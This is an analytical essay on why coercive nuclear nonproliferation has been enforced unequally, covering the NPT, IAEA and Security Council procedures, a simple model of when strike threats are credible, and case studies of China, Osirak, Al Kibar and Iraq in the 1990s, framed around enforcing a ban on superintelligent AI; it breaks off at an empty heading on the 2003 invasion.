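# Unequal enforcement of nuclear nonproliferation, and what it implies for enforcing limits on AI by force

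## The rules against nuclear spread and the means of enforcing them

Coercive nonproliferation is the use of sanctions, threats, sabotage or force to stop a state from getting nuclear weapons. Few states have been targeted. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States led an invasion of Iraq in 2003. Libya gave up a secret weapons programme in December 2003 after years under sanctions. Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the two went to war with Iran again in February 2026. Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea built nuclear weapons and kept them, and no state has attacked North Korea over its programme.

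Critics call this selective enforcement. They charge that powerful states use force to keep weak states from arming but leave alone those that are strong, already armed or friendly. The charge also matters for AI, because some draft treaties would ban building artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is AI that far exceeds human ability, and would back the ban with force. If the nuclear rules in practice bind only states that cannot hit back, a ban on ASI might end up binding only the same kind of state. Testing the charge requires knowing what the nuclear rules are and who has the power to enforce them.

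### The bargain of 1968

The main rule is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which divides its members into nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states. Article IX, as published in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. doc.surf's encyclopedia entry *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* lists the five states that qualify and the years of their first tests: the United States (1945), Russia, then the Soviet Union (1949), the United Kingdom (1952), France (1960) and China (1964). Because a later test cannot qualify a state, India, which first tested in 1974, could join the treaty only by disarming.

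Every other member promises under Article II not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Under Article III it must also accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and Article VI commits all parties, including the five, to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

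Inspectors check whether states without nuclear weapons are keeping their promise not to acquire them, but no agency has the job of finding a nuclear-weapon state in breach of its disarmament commitment under Article VI, which has no deadline. When the members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, 173 states renewed their renunciation of nuclear weapons in exchange for a renewed commitment by the five nuclear-weapon states to eliminate theirs eventually. By 2005, according to *Why a New Strategy?*, a chapter in a study published that year by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, most countries felt that the five did not intend to keep that commitment.

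Article IV causes a different problem, because the equipment that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can also enrich it for bombs, and the treaty does not define "peaceful". A member can therefore move lawfully towards the nuclear threshold, the point at which it has, or others believe it has, a usable weapon. Keeping the means to build a weapon quickly without building one is called hedging. A hedging state can also leave the treaty. Under Article X, each party decides for itself whether "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests", and must give three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, in 2003. Iran may consider it. The Insider's *Iran refused to discuss the return of inspectors with the IAEA while the US threatens new strikes* (in Russian, November 2026) reported that on 12 November the Assembly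 of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, urged the leadership to look at withdrawal.

Lawyers and former officials have tried to close this loophole. The Carnegie Endowment's *Strengthening Enforcement*, from the same 2005 study, proposed that the Security Council bar any state that leaves the treaty from using nuclear equipment it acquired from abroad while a member. Under the proposal, the Council or the supplier states could authorise the destruction of that equipment as a last resort. Neither the Council nor the suppliers have made this a binding rule.

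India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A non-party has not accepted the treaty's duties, so it breaks no promise under the treaty by building nuclear weapons. The Carnegie study concedes that the three "broke no covenant" but argues that their status undermines the whole arrangement. The Security Council can still act against non-parties, because it may act on any threat to international peace. When India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the Council condemned the tests but imposed no sanctions.

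### From an inspector's report to the Security Council

The NPT has no penalty clause. Enforcement runs through the Statute of the IAEA, the agency's founding charter of 1956, and from there to the United Nations. Goldschmidt (2009), in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, drew on his years as the agency's head of safeguards to break the procedure into five steps:

1. Inspectors report non-compliance to the director general.
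2. The director general sends the report to the Board of Governors, on which 35 member states sit.
3. The Board makes a formal finding of non-compliance.
4. It calls on the state to put things right at once.
5. It reports the state to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.

The Board decides by simple majority, and no member has a veto. Its own penalties are modest. It may cut off the agency's technical assistance and ask for the return of supplied equipment. The General Conference of all members may suspend a persistent violator by a two-thirds vote. Harsher penalties have to come from the Council.

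Governments have room to choose at the third step. The Statute obliges the Board to report any non-compliance it finds, but the Board can avoid this by not making a finding. In November 2004 it considered South Korea, whose scientists had enriched uranium and separated plutonium in undeclared experiments. The Board expressed "serious concern" but passed no resolution. It treated Egypt, which had failed to report nuclear material and facilities, in much the same way in 2005. Goldschmidt regards both as cases of non-compliance, though the Board did not call them that, and thinks politics at least partly explains the decision on South Korea, an ally of the United States.

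The Board's treatment of states depended on more than their friendship with Washington. South Korea had reported its own experiments, which were on a laboratory scale. Libya was an adversary of Washington and had run an undeclared weapons programme for years. The Board found it non-compliant in March 2004, but reported the matter to the Security Council "for information purposes only" and commended Libya for its cooperation. The Council then welcomed Libya's decision to disarm. The Board also held off on a finding against Iran in November 2003, after Tehran had agreed to suspend enrichment. It made the finding in September 2005 and sent the case to the Council in February 2006. So in these years the Board rewarded states that confessed and cooperated, including one adversary, and it was also gentler with two states on good terms with Washington. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna,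 counted six findings of non-compliance in the agency's history up to that year.

In the latest Iranian case, force came about fifteen months before the referral to the Security Council that is supposed to precede it. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance over what the resolution, as quoted in the Saudi Gazette, called its "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and sites. Israel began bombing the next day. The Statute sets no time limit for the report to the Council, and the Board voted to send it only on 9 September 2026, by 23 to 3 with eight abstentions; Russia, China and Niger voted against (Murphy 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, Reuters).

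Chapter VII of the UN Charter allows the Security Council to impose sanctions or authorise military force against a threat to peace, but such a resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and fails if any of the five permanent members votes against it. The permanent members are the same five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states, although in 1968 the government in Taipei still held China's seat. Each can therefore block sanctions over its own arsenal or an ally's. According to the Carnegie study, the permanent members, including the United States, also often avoid enforcement because a precedent might later limit their own freedom.

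Two Security Council votes in the autumn of 2026 show how the veto works. In September the United States asked the Council to extend for a year the mandate of the experts who monitor sanctions on Iran. According to Euronews' *Russia, China block US push to maintain UN oversight of Iran sanctions* (2026), eleven members voted in favour, Somalia and Pakistan abstained, and Russia and China vetoed the draft. On 27 October the Council voted on whether to hold a meeting about the IAEA's referral. Kayhan's *UN Security Council meeting after the Agency's referral of Iran's file* (2026), a report in Persian by a hardline Tehran daily, gives the same tally of eleven to two with two abstentions. The motion carried because the veto does not apply to procedural questions.

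Diplomats once found a way round the veto. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lifted UN sanctions but included a mechanism known as snapback, which any participant could trigger. The old sanctions would then return unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, so a veto could only help bring them back. France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered snapback in August 2025, the Council failed to pass such a resolution, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, according to the UN Secretariat's position in a June 2026 United Nations press release. Russia and China, two of Iran's most powerful partners, deny that any of this took effect and treat the sanctions as void. The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reported that Washington now wants a monitoring panel outside the Council.

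### Pressure without the Council

A state that cannot get a Security Council resolution can act on its own, and the United States has the most means to do so. Acts of Congress cut off aid, arms sales or credit to governments that trade in sensitive nuclear technology outside safeguards or that test a nuclear device. Some of these laws also penalise foreign companies for dealing with the targeted country. The penalties require neither an IAEA finding nor a Security Council vote, so they can also apply to states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

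Congress has also given the president power under most of these laws, sometimes by later amendment, to waive a sanction that would otherwise apply. This power has a legitimate use, because a penalty that nobody can lift gives its target no incentive to comply. Washington's decision in April 2004 to stop applying the Iran–Libya Sanctions Act to Libya, for example, was part of Libya's reward for disarming. But a president can also use a waiver to excuse a state that has not complied at all, as happened with Pakistan when the United States needed its help in Afghanistan. The Carnegie study found that Washington had "routinely" put proliferation behind other strategic and economic interests in its dealings with Pakistan, Israel and Iraq. It also found that the George W. Bush administration shifted its attention from the weapons themselves to the regimes that held or sought them. Enforcement on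 that basis is deliberately selective, which its defenders would justify by arguing that a weapon is more dangerous in some hands than in others.

The means of enforcement include inspections, sanctions, sabotage and preventive strikes. Inspections need the target's consent, and only they give reliable knowledge of what the target has. Sanctions do not need consent, but they depend on other governments and companies joining in. They make a programme more expensive but leave its equipment running. Sabotage destroys equipment in secret. The standard example is the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010 and was useful partly because no government had to admit to it or answer for it. A preventive strike is an open attack meant to stop a future danger rather than respond to an attack already under way. The UN Charter permits force only in self-defence or with the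 Security Council's authorisation, and the NPT's preamble recalls the Charter's ban on the threat or use of force. Israel and the United States had no authorisation from the Security Council when they bombed Iran in June 2025.

These tools can also interfere with one another. Since those strikes, Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. In November 2026 the IAEA reported that it could not conclude that Iran had diverted no declared nuclear material (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*), and its inspectors had recently reached only the power station at Bushehr. Tehran says it will not negotiate over inspections under threat of attack. Western governments reject this reason, and at the Board's meeting on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at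 IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Both complaints can be valid, since Iran owes inspectors access under its safeguards agreement whatever the provocation, and the bombing has left the agency knowing less about Iran's uranium than before.

### Four candidate explanations

When enforcers bomb one state and grant another a waiver, most critics attribute the difference to the states' power to retaliate. On this view, enforcers spare a state that could do them, or an ally they care about, more harm than a strike is worth. The harm need not be nuclear; enough artillery or missiles within range of a friendly capital might deter a strike.

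One possible explanation for unequal enforcement is when a programme is discovered. A programme is easiest to destroy while it consists of a reactor under construction or a few halls of centrifuges, and the chance to do so largely disappears once the state crosses the nuclear threshold. On this explanation, the states that kept their weapons would be those that finished before anyone noticed or decided to act. Timing overlaps with retaliation as an explanation, because a state that has crossed the threshold can threaten a nuclear reply. The two explanations differ when a state could already do grave damage with conventional weapons, or when an enforcer knew of a programme early enough to act and still held back.

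If enforcement depends on a state's alignment with the enforcer, allies and useful partners escape penalties that adversaries face for the same conduct. They can lose this protection when the enforcer's interests change, even if their nuclear programmes have not changed.

The legal explanation for unequal enforcement is treaty status. Iraq, Libya and Iran joined the NPT and broke the safeguards duties that came with it, while India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. If this explains the pattern, much of what looks like selective enforcement comes from treating states that broke the treaty differently from states that never signed it.

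Israel fits all four explanations because it has nuclear weapons, acquired them early, has close ties to the United States and never joined the treaty. Looking at Israel alone therefore cannot separate the explanations. North Korea and Pakistan are more useful for telling them apart. North Korea was a party to the treaty until 2003 and has been an adversary of the United States throughout. Pakistan never joined, and the United States has punished it at some times and excused it at others.

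## When a threat to attack a nuclear programme is credible

A threat to bomb another state's nuclear plants is credible when the target believes that the enforcer, the government making the threat, would rather attack than let the programme continue. In its simplest form, an enforcer gains by attacking only if

p × L > C + r × D

Here p is the chance that the strike works, and L is the loss that the enforcer avoids if it does. C is the cost of the operation, r is the chance that the target retaliates, and D is the damage that retaliation would do. All five are the enforcer's estimates and can be wrong.

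A strike destroys buildings and machines but not the scientists' knowledge, so it works if it sets the programme back by years, and L is the harm that the enforcer expects to escape in those years. *Of Carrots and Sticks or Air Power as a Nonproliferation Tool* (Wolf, 1994), a thesis by a US Air Force major, concedes that a determined and fairly wealthy state is very hard to stop for good, but argues that delay is still worth having. Enforcers may overrate L. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* cites a study of more than 200 threats made between 1918 and 2001, which found that nuclear-armed states were no better than others at blackmailing their adversaries.

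The cost C includes the political harm to the attacker as well as aircraft and crews. India dropped a plan to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s partly because officials feared that other governments would condemn it. When estimating retaliation, the enforcer should count only the damage that the strike itself provokes. This is less for a state already at war with the target, which is suffering much of the damage anyway.

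The four explanations for unequal enforcement affect different parts of this calculation. A target's power to retaliate raises D. Late discovery lowers p, and also raises D if the target already has a weapon. Friendship lowers L, because an enforcer has less to fear from a friend's bomb. Treaty status matters least, since a breach of the NPT may soften condemnation of a strike but does not affect the target's defences.

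### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative, in arbitrary units of harm, and don't describe a real country. The top row shows a state before it has a few deliverable warheads, and the bottom row shows it afterwards. The middle row shows the same state without the bomb but with artillery in range of the capital of one of the enforcer's allies.

| Situation | p | L | C | r | D | Gain (p × L) | Cost (C + r × D) |
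|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bomb, weak conventional forces | 0.8 | 100 | 10 | 0.5 | 40 | 80 | 30 |
| No bomb, artillery near an ally's capital | 0.8 | 100 | 10 | 0.5 | 200 | 80 | 110 |
| A few deliverable warheads | 0.3 | 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 2,000 | 30 | 210 |

A threat against a state with no bomb and weak forces is credible, because the enforcer gains 80 at a cost of 30. Once the state has warheads, p falls, since the enforcer must now find weapons that the state can move and hide. The cost is then seven times the gain, even though the example assumes that a nuclear reply is unlikely because it would invite the state's own destruction. The attack would be worthwhile only if the enforcer put the chance of a nuclear reply below 1 per cent. Better intelligence hardly helps, because even with p back at 0.8 the gain is 80 against a cost of 210.

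An attack's chance of success usually starts to fall well before the programme has a warhead. Fuhrmann points out that Iraq's programme in 1981 and Syria's in 2007 each depended on one main facility, whereas Iran, when he wrote, had about six sites that an attacker would probably have had to destroy.

The difficulty with attacking very early is that the enforcer cannot be sure the programme will ever produce a weapon. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro 2016) counts ten states that have built nuclear weapons and more than a dozen others that had programmes with a military side and gave them up. Suppose the enforcer in the example gives the programme one chance in four of succeeding. The loss it can expect to avoid drops from 100 to 25, and a gain of 20 no longer covers a cost of 30. The window for attack therefore runs from when the enforcer becomes convinced that the danger is real until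 the state can do unacceptable damage in return.

Conventional weapons can deter an attack before a state has a nuclear weapon, as the middle row shows. The strike is as likely to succeed as before, and the state is no nearer a bomb, but retaliation that would do more than 140 units of damage is enough to deter the enforcer. The usual example is the artillery that North Korea has aimed at Seoul. Such a state can build nuclear weapons without there ever being a time when attacking it would have been worthwhile.

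### Why compliance has to bring safety

A target that believes in the attack may still refuse to give in. What matters to the target is how far giving up the programme would reduce its risk of attack. Let a be the chance that the enforcer attacks if the state keeps building, b the chance that it attacks even if the state stops, H the harm an attack would do, and V the value the state puts on having the bomb. The state has reason to stop only if

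(a − b) × H > V

If a is 0.6, H is 100 and V is 30, a state that puts the chance of attack after disarming at 0.1 reduces its expected harm by 50 if it stops and loses 30, so it stops. If it puts that chance at 0.4, stopping reduces its expected harm by only 20, so it keeps building, even though the threat is just as credible.

An enforcer can therefore weaken its own threat by talking about overthrowing the target's government. If the enforcer objects only to the programme, L falls to almost nothing once the programme is gone, and the enforcer has no reason left to attack. If it objects to the government, L stays high after disarmament, and an attack may even become more likely, since a state that has given up its deterrent can do less damage in return. The George W. Bush administration's shift of attention from weapons to regimes had this problem. Libya's government, which disarmed in 2003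 and fell in 2011 after a NATO air campaign, became the standard warning against trusting a promise of safety in return for disarmament.

### Weak states without protectors

Debs and Monteiro, political scientists at Yale, turned this kind of reasoning into a general theory of which states get nuclear weapons. In their account, a state needs both willingness and opportunity. It is willing if nuclear weapons would improve its security by more than the programme costs, and it has the opportunity if no adversary can credibly threaten a preventive attack. Both conditions depend on how grave a threat the state faces, how strong its conventional forces are, and whether it has a reliable ally.

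A state with weak conventional forces wants nuclear weapons more because they would improve its position most. For the same reason, its adversaries stand to lose more if it gets them, and they can attack it with few losses. A strong state is harder to attack and needs nuclear weapons less, so it will build them only if it faces a very serious threat. The Soviet Union faced such a threat, and high-ranking American officials argued for attacking it before it could get nuclear weapons. The United States did not attack, although it was then the only nuclear power, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

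An ally removes a state's wish for a bomb if the state fully trusts its protection. If the state only half trusts the ally, the wish remains, and the alliance still makes an attack more dangerous for adversaries. The states that built the bomb were therefore gravely threatened and either strong or allied with an unreliable protector. Debs and Monteiro argue that weak, unprotected states cannot get nuclear weapons, even though the weapons may suit them. They found no case of a relatively weak state that built the bomb without a nuclear ally committed to retaliating for an attack.

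The theory also predicts that a protector will treat its allies unequally. It can threaten to abandon an ally that seeks the bomb, but the threat works only on an ally that could not defend itself alone. American threats of abandonment stopped Taiwan's nuclear programme but not Israel's. To keep a stronger ally from building a bomb, the protector has to offer it more protection.

Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international relations, argued that no country had been able to stop a determined state from going nuclear. Iraq, South Korea and Taiwan count against that view, since all three faced lasting threats and none got the bomb. Debs and Monteiro claim that a weak state needs a stronger ally's protection to get the bomb, and the weak point in their claim is how they decide who counts as protected. They classify North Korea and Pakistan as "loose allies" of stronger powers. But if China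 would not have fought for North Korea, then North Korea was a weak state that armed itself without protection, and its success would have to be explained by its artillery, which could deter an attack.

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) uses a formal model to show how secrecy affects the threat of preventive war. In the model, if an adversary can see perfectly whether a state is arming, the threat deters the state and nobody fights. If the state can arm in secret, it may be tempted to finish a weapon before its adversaries can stop it. They know this and may attack without conclusive evidence, which is how the paper explains the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Inspections can therefore protect the state being inspected, and a state that shuts inspectors out, as Iran has done at its bombed sites, makes an attack based only on suspicion more likely.

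### What the record of attacks shows

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) ran the broadest statistical test, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*. They collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a government struck, or seriously considered striking, nuclear facilities in a state without nuclear weapons.

The main finding of Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) is that states attack nuclear programmes, or consider doing so, when they feel highly threatened by a particular country's bomb. Three things raise that sense of threat: a history of violent conflict between the two states, a highly authoritarian government in the target, and divergent foreign policies. In the journal version, the estimate for violent conflict is 2.845 (standard error 1.006). Another team reran the original data and code in 2020 and got the same result. The implied 95 per cent range is roughly 0.9 to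 4.8, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

This supports the L in the inequality. The study's finding on retaliation, however, contradicts the model. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor fear of international condemnation deterred attackers, and concluded that states will accept serious consequences to stop a bomb they fear.

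There are several reasons to keep the retaliation term. The data cover only targets without nuclear weapons, so they cannot show how enforcers respond to the risk of a nuclear reply. A government that prepares a strike and then abandons it for fear of the consequences still counts as having seriously considered attacking, so a test of what leads states to consider attacks will miss the deterrence. There are also few cases. Fuhrmann counts attacks on more than a dozen occasions since 1941, and only a handful took place outside a war between states. British commandos, Allied bombers and saboteurs attacked the heavy-water plant in occupied Norway between 1942 and 1944. Iranian jets hit Iraq's Osiraq reactor days after Iraq invaded in September 1980, and Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr from 1984. In these wartime cases, the attacking governments were already under attack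 from their enemies, so one more raid added little to the retaliation they could expect.

Attacks that governments considered but never carried out are better evidence about deterrence than the statistics, which cover very few peacetime cases. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Kahuta and called it off at the last minute, and in 1984 Pakistani officials considered bombing Indian nuclear sites. In the 1970s the Soviet Union proposed a joint attack on a South African enrichment plant, and Washington turned it down. In 1994 the United States prepared to risk war over North Korea's programme before settling for a deal. Fuhrmann's chapter finds that cost was mostly statistically insignificant, yet it gives high military costs as part of the reason Washington did not attack China or North Korea. Officials' stated reasons are open to doubt, because a leader who never believed in a strike can blame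 the risk.

### China in 1963–64 and in 1969

China's programme separates explanations for unequal enforcement that overlap in other cases. In the early 1960s China was an adversary of the United States, so it could not expect the leniency shown to a friend. The NPT did not yet exist, so China's legal status neither protected nor condemned it. The CIA was assessing China's ability to develop atomic weapons in June 1955, nine years before the first Chinese test, so the programme was not a surprise.

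The prospect of a Chinese bomb deeply worried President Kennedy, and he seriously considered using force. Fuhrmann, drawing on archival work by William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, lists options that included using tactical nuclear weapons against Chinese plants and sending Taiwanese saboteurs to the mainland. Washington chose not to attack, and China tested a nuclear bomb in October 1964.

Fuhrmann attributes the decision partly to a belief that the military costs were too high. That puts China in the middle row of the worked example. It could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, but it had a very large army and had fought American troops in Korea only a decade earlier. Its alliance with Moscow, which might have made an attack more dangerous, was breaking up. Alternatively, American officials may have come to think that they could live with a small Chinese arsenal, so that L was lower than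 Kennedy's alarm suggests. The decision alone doesn't show which explanation is right, because a smaller loss and a larger cost would both lead to it. Either explanation counts against timing as the reason, because Washington had years of warning and still held back.

In 1969, during a border crisis, the Soviet Union seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear facilities, although China had been a nuclear power for about five years. Waltz thought preventive strikes on nuclear-armed states "hard to imagine", but Fuhrmann cites the Soviet case as evidence that governments do consider them. The case is consistent with the inequality, because D depends on how many warheads the target could deliver and to which cities, and Moscow might have thought it could bear retaliation from such a young arsenal.

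The Soviet Union did not attack. China opened border talks that autumn and kept its weapons. Its army was as much a reason for Soviet caution as its few warheads, so the crisis does not show how much the warheads alone did to deter an attack.

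## Iraq and Syria: what bombing, inspection and invasion did

Unlike China in the 1960s, Iraq in 1981 could do little to retaliate against an attacker. It had no bomb, its programme depended on one main site near Baghdad, and its army had been fighting Iran since the previous September. Over the next 22 years foreign governments bombed its nuclear sites, sent in inspectors and invaded, so Iraq is the best case for comparing these methods of enforcement.

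### The raid on Osirak

Iraq signed the NPT in 1969 and began to consider nuclear weapons as early as 1971, because it feared that Israel had them. Dan Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005) reports that Iraq then asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, which would have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France instead agreed in 1975 to sell it Osirak, a research reactor that was much worse at making plutonium. Saddam Hussein, then vice president, publicly called the purchase a first step towards an Arab atomic weapon.

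Israel tried sabotage before bombing. In April 1979 its agents set off explosions at a French plant near Toulon, damaging reactor cores due to go to Iraq. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in Iraq, which had not yet started up, in less than two minutes. Ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian died.

Israel faced few consequences for the raid. Libya wanted to hit back at Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site, but Fuhrmann reports that Iraq showed little interest in joining. The Security Council condemned the raid, said that Iraq should receive compensation, and called on Israel to join the NPT and put its nuclear programme under IAEA safeguards (Shafaq News, *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981*). The Council imposed no sanctions, and Israel did not join the treaty. Iraq, an NPT member that admitted inspectors, had lost its reactor to Israel, which was outside the treaty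 and kept inspectors out of Dimona.

### Whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb

Supporters of the raid argue that without it Saddam would have had nuclear weapons when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the war that followed, thanked the Israeli pilots. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated that the raid delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by up to 15 years.

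That argument depends on how much plutonium Osirak could have made, and the estimates Reiter collected differ by a factor of 25. The most advanced bomb designs need about 5 kilograms. Iraq may not have been able to build one, so the times below are minimums.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1983 | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
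| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |
| Jeremy Tamsett, who defends the raid | 25 kg | about 10 weeks |

The CIA thought that Iraq could make 10 kilograms of plutonium a year by surrounding the core with a blanket of uranium, but that the French or the IAEA would be likely to notice. French technicians worked at the site continuously. Making enough plutonium for one weapon would have meant moving radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times, and the reactor would have burned far more fuel than research required. France supplied the fuel and could have stopped. It had shipped about 12 kilograms of the weapons-grade fuel in the contract in 1980, but was trying to replace that fuel with a type that could not be used in a bomb. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) describes declassified American documents, which strongly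 suggest that the European suppliers had already contained the danger.

Defenders of the Israeli raid reply that Iraq had shown it could evade inspections. After an Iranian air raid in 1980, Iraq kept IAEA inspectors out for months, saying the building was unsafe. But some French technicians stayed, and the agency later accounted for all the fuel. The case against the Israeli raid does depend on France being willing to cut off a paying customer. France's record on that is fairly good, since it had withheld the more dangerous reactor and later declined to rebuild Osirak.

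Iraq's response to the raid is the stronger evidence against it. Saddam released Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading nuclear physicist whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him that Iraq needed a deterrent against Israel. According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* gives a tenfold increase, so the size of the growth is uncertain, though both sources report a large one. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse their plants. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the NPT as cover, saying, "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them."

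Tamsett's best argument is that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriching uranium, which it had not mastered by 1991. Reiter replies that Iraq was making progress with enrichment. In August 1990 it had one working centrifuge and plans for a thousand, and Jafar expected to have enough uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994. Reiter also points out that Iraq had not yet solved the problems of designing a weapon, which would have delayed a bomb made from either material. On his account, Iraq would not have had a bomb by 1991 even without the raid.

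Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), a history of Iraq's nuclear programme based on new Iraqi sources, concludes that the raid on Osirak had "mixed effects". The raid set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but it also pushed Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Ten years later, despite great inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon. Her Belfer Center policy brief from the same year, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, adds that Iraq wanted Osirak for know-how it could use in a later reactor that inspectors would not be watching, and never meant it to make plutonium for bombs.

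Her account conflicts with Reiter's claim that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon in December 1979, before the raid. Reiter's source is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist whom former colleagues and a former weapons inspector have accused of exaggeration or worse, so her version seems more reliable. Defenders of the raid can still reply that if the Iraqis wanted Osirak as training for a secret reactor, then Saddam, at war with Iran and afraid of Israel, might have started a weapons programme anyway, with French-trained staff and an easier route to plutonium. That can't be ruled out, but the programme Iraq built after 1981 was larger than the one Israel bombed, and foreign technicians were no longer there to watch it.

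### Al Kibar and the evidence on air strikes

In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor at Al Kibar that Syria was building with North Korean help and had not yet started up. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert had first asked George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush wrote in his memoir that the US Air Force could have destroyed the target "no sweat", but that bombing a sovereign country without warning or an announced justification would cause "severe blowback". But few leaders condemned Israel. Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep the IAEA from learning more about the site, and nobody has produced evidence that it rebuilt the programme.

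The raid on Syria's reactor is the clearest apparent success for a preventive strike, and the contrast with Iraq has several possible causes. Syria relied on a foreign supplier and had little of its own to rebuild with, while Iraq had oil money and, by 1990, centrifuge technology bought from West Germany. The Syrian reactor was secret, so bombing it did not drive away inspectors or foreign engineers the way the Osirak raid did. Syria fell into civil war in 2011, so its failure to rebuild after that year is weak evidence of the raid's effect.

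Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, concluded that some attacks had hindered the programmes they targeted. Attacks succeeded when the programme was in one place that the attacker knew about and outsiders then refused to help rebuild it, as France did with Iraq. Wartime attacks on the heavy-water plant in occupied Norway achieved less. Germany lost a few months' production after one large air raid in 1943.

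Braut-Hegghammer hypothesises that the effect of a strike depends on how advanced the target's nuclear programme is. A state that is only starting may decide that rebuilding costs too much, while a state that can already make its own nuclear fuel can recover quickly and has a new reason to want a deterrent. Syria fits this pattern, but Iraq in 1981 fits less well. Its programme was at an early stage, yet it rebuilt on a much larger scale, which suggests that money and the ruler's determination matter as much as technical progress. With so few cases, the hypothesis is only a reasonable guess. It did predict trouble for strikes on Iran, whose programme in 2011 was far more advanced than Iraq's or Syria's had been.

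### Bombs, inspectors and sanctions, 1991–1998

The American-led war to free Kuwait in early 1991 interrupted the Iraqi programme. Coalition aircraft bombed the Tuwaitha research centre outside Baghdad and other nuclear plants, but many bombs missed, and some sites escaped because American planners did not know where they were or that they existed. An enrichment plant at Zaafaraniyah survived largely intact.

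Inspectors dismantled what the bombing had left. The ceasefire terms required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and sanctions were to remain until it did. The IAEA handled the nuclear part and a new UN commission, UNSCOM, handled the others. The agency removed or sealed all the uranium it knew of and destroyed the plants for making more. The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) repeats the agency's October 1997 finding that nothing indicated Iraq could still produce weapon-usable material in significant amounts. By December 1998 the agency had no unresolved nuclear disarmament issues with Iraq, only some questions about its past nuclear programme.

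Force sometimes helped the inspectors. In January 1993 the US Navy fired cruise missiles at Zaafaraniyah to punish Iraq for not fully complying with inspections. Fuhrmann writes that this significantly curtailed one of Iraq's enrichment programmes. But the Iraq Survey Group, the mainly American team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion, later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991, which would mean the missiles destroyed leftover equipment.

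Sanctions gave Saddam a reason not to restart a weapons programme. *Regime Strategic Intent* (Iraq Survey Group, 2004) drew on long interviews with his captured ministers and aides. It found that his main aim from 1991 to 2003 was to get sanctions lifted, and that a restart would have put this at risk. Some of the prisoners faced trial and had reason to slant their answers, but the inspectors' physical evidence supports the same conclusion.

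Inspection therefore ended Iraq's programme, but not on its own. Saddam admitted inspectors only because he had lost a war, and he tolerated them for seven years largely because he wanted to sell oil freely. Bombing alone had failed twice, since the 1981 raid led Iraq to expand the programme and the 1991 air campaign left parts of it standing.

The arrangement collapsed in 1998. The Survey Group found that by then Saddam believed he had met the Council's demands and that sanctions would continue regardless. On 31 October President Clinton signed a law that committed the United States to supporting Saddam's removal, and Iraq announced the same day that it would stop cooperating with UN inspectors. The law confirmed that Washington wanted Saddam gone whether or not he disarmed, though it can hardly have caused a decision made public that day. The inspectors left in December, just before American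 and British aircraft and missiles struck Iraq for four days. Only one target, a plant that held machine tools for making centrifuges, appears to have mattered to the nuclear programme. For the next four years the IAEA relied mainly on satellite images, which it called no substitute for visits.

### The invasion of 2003

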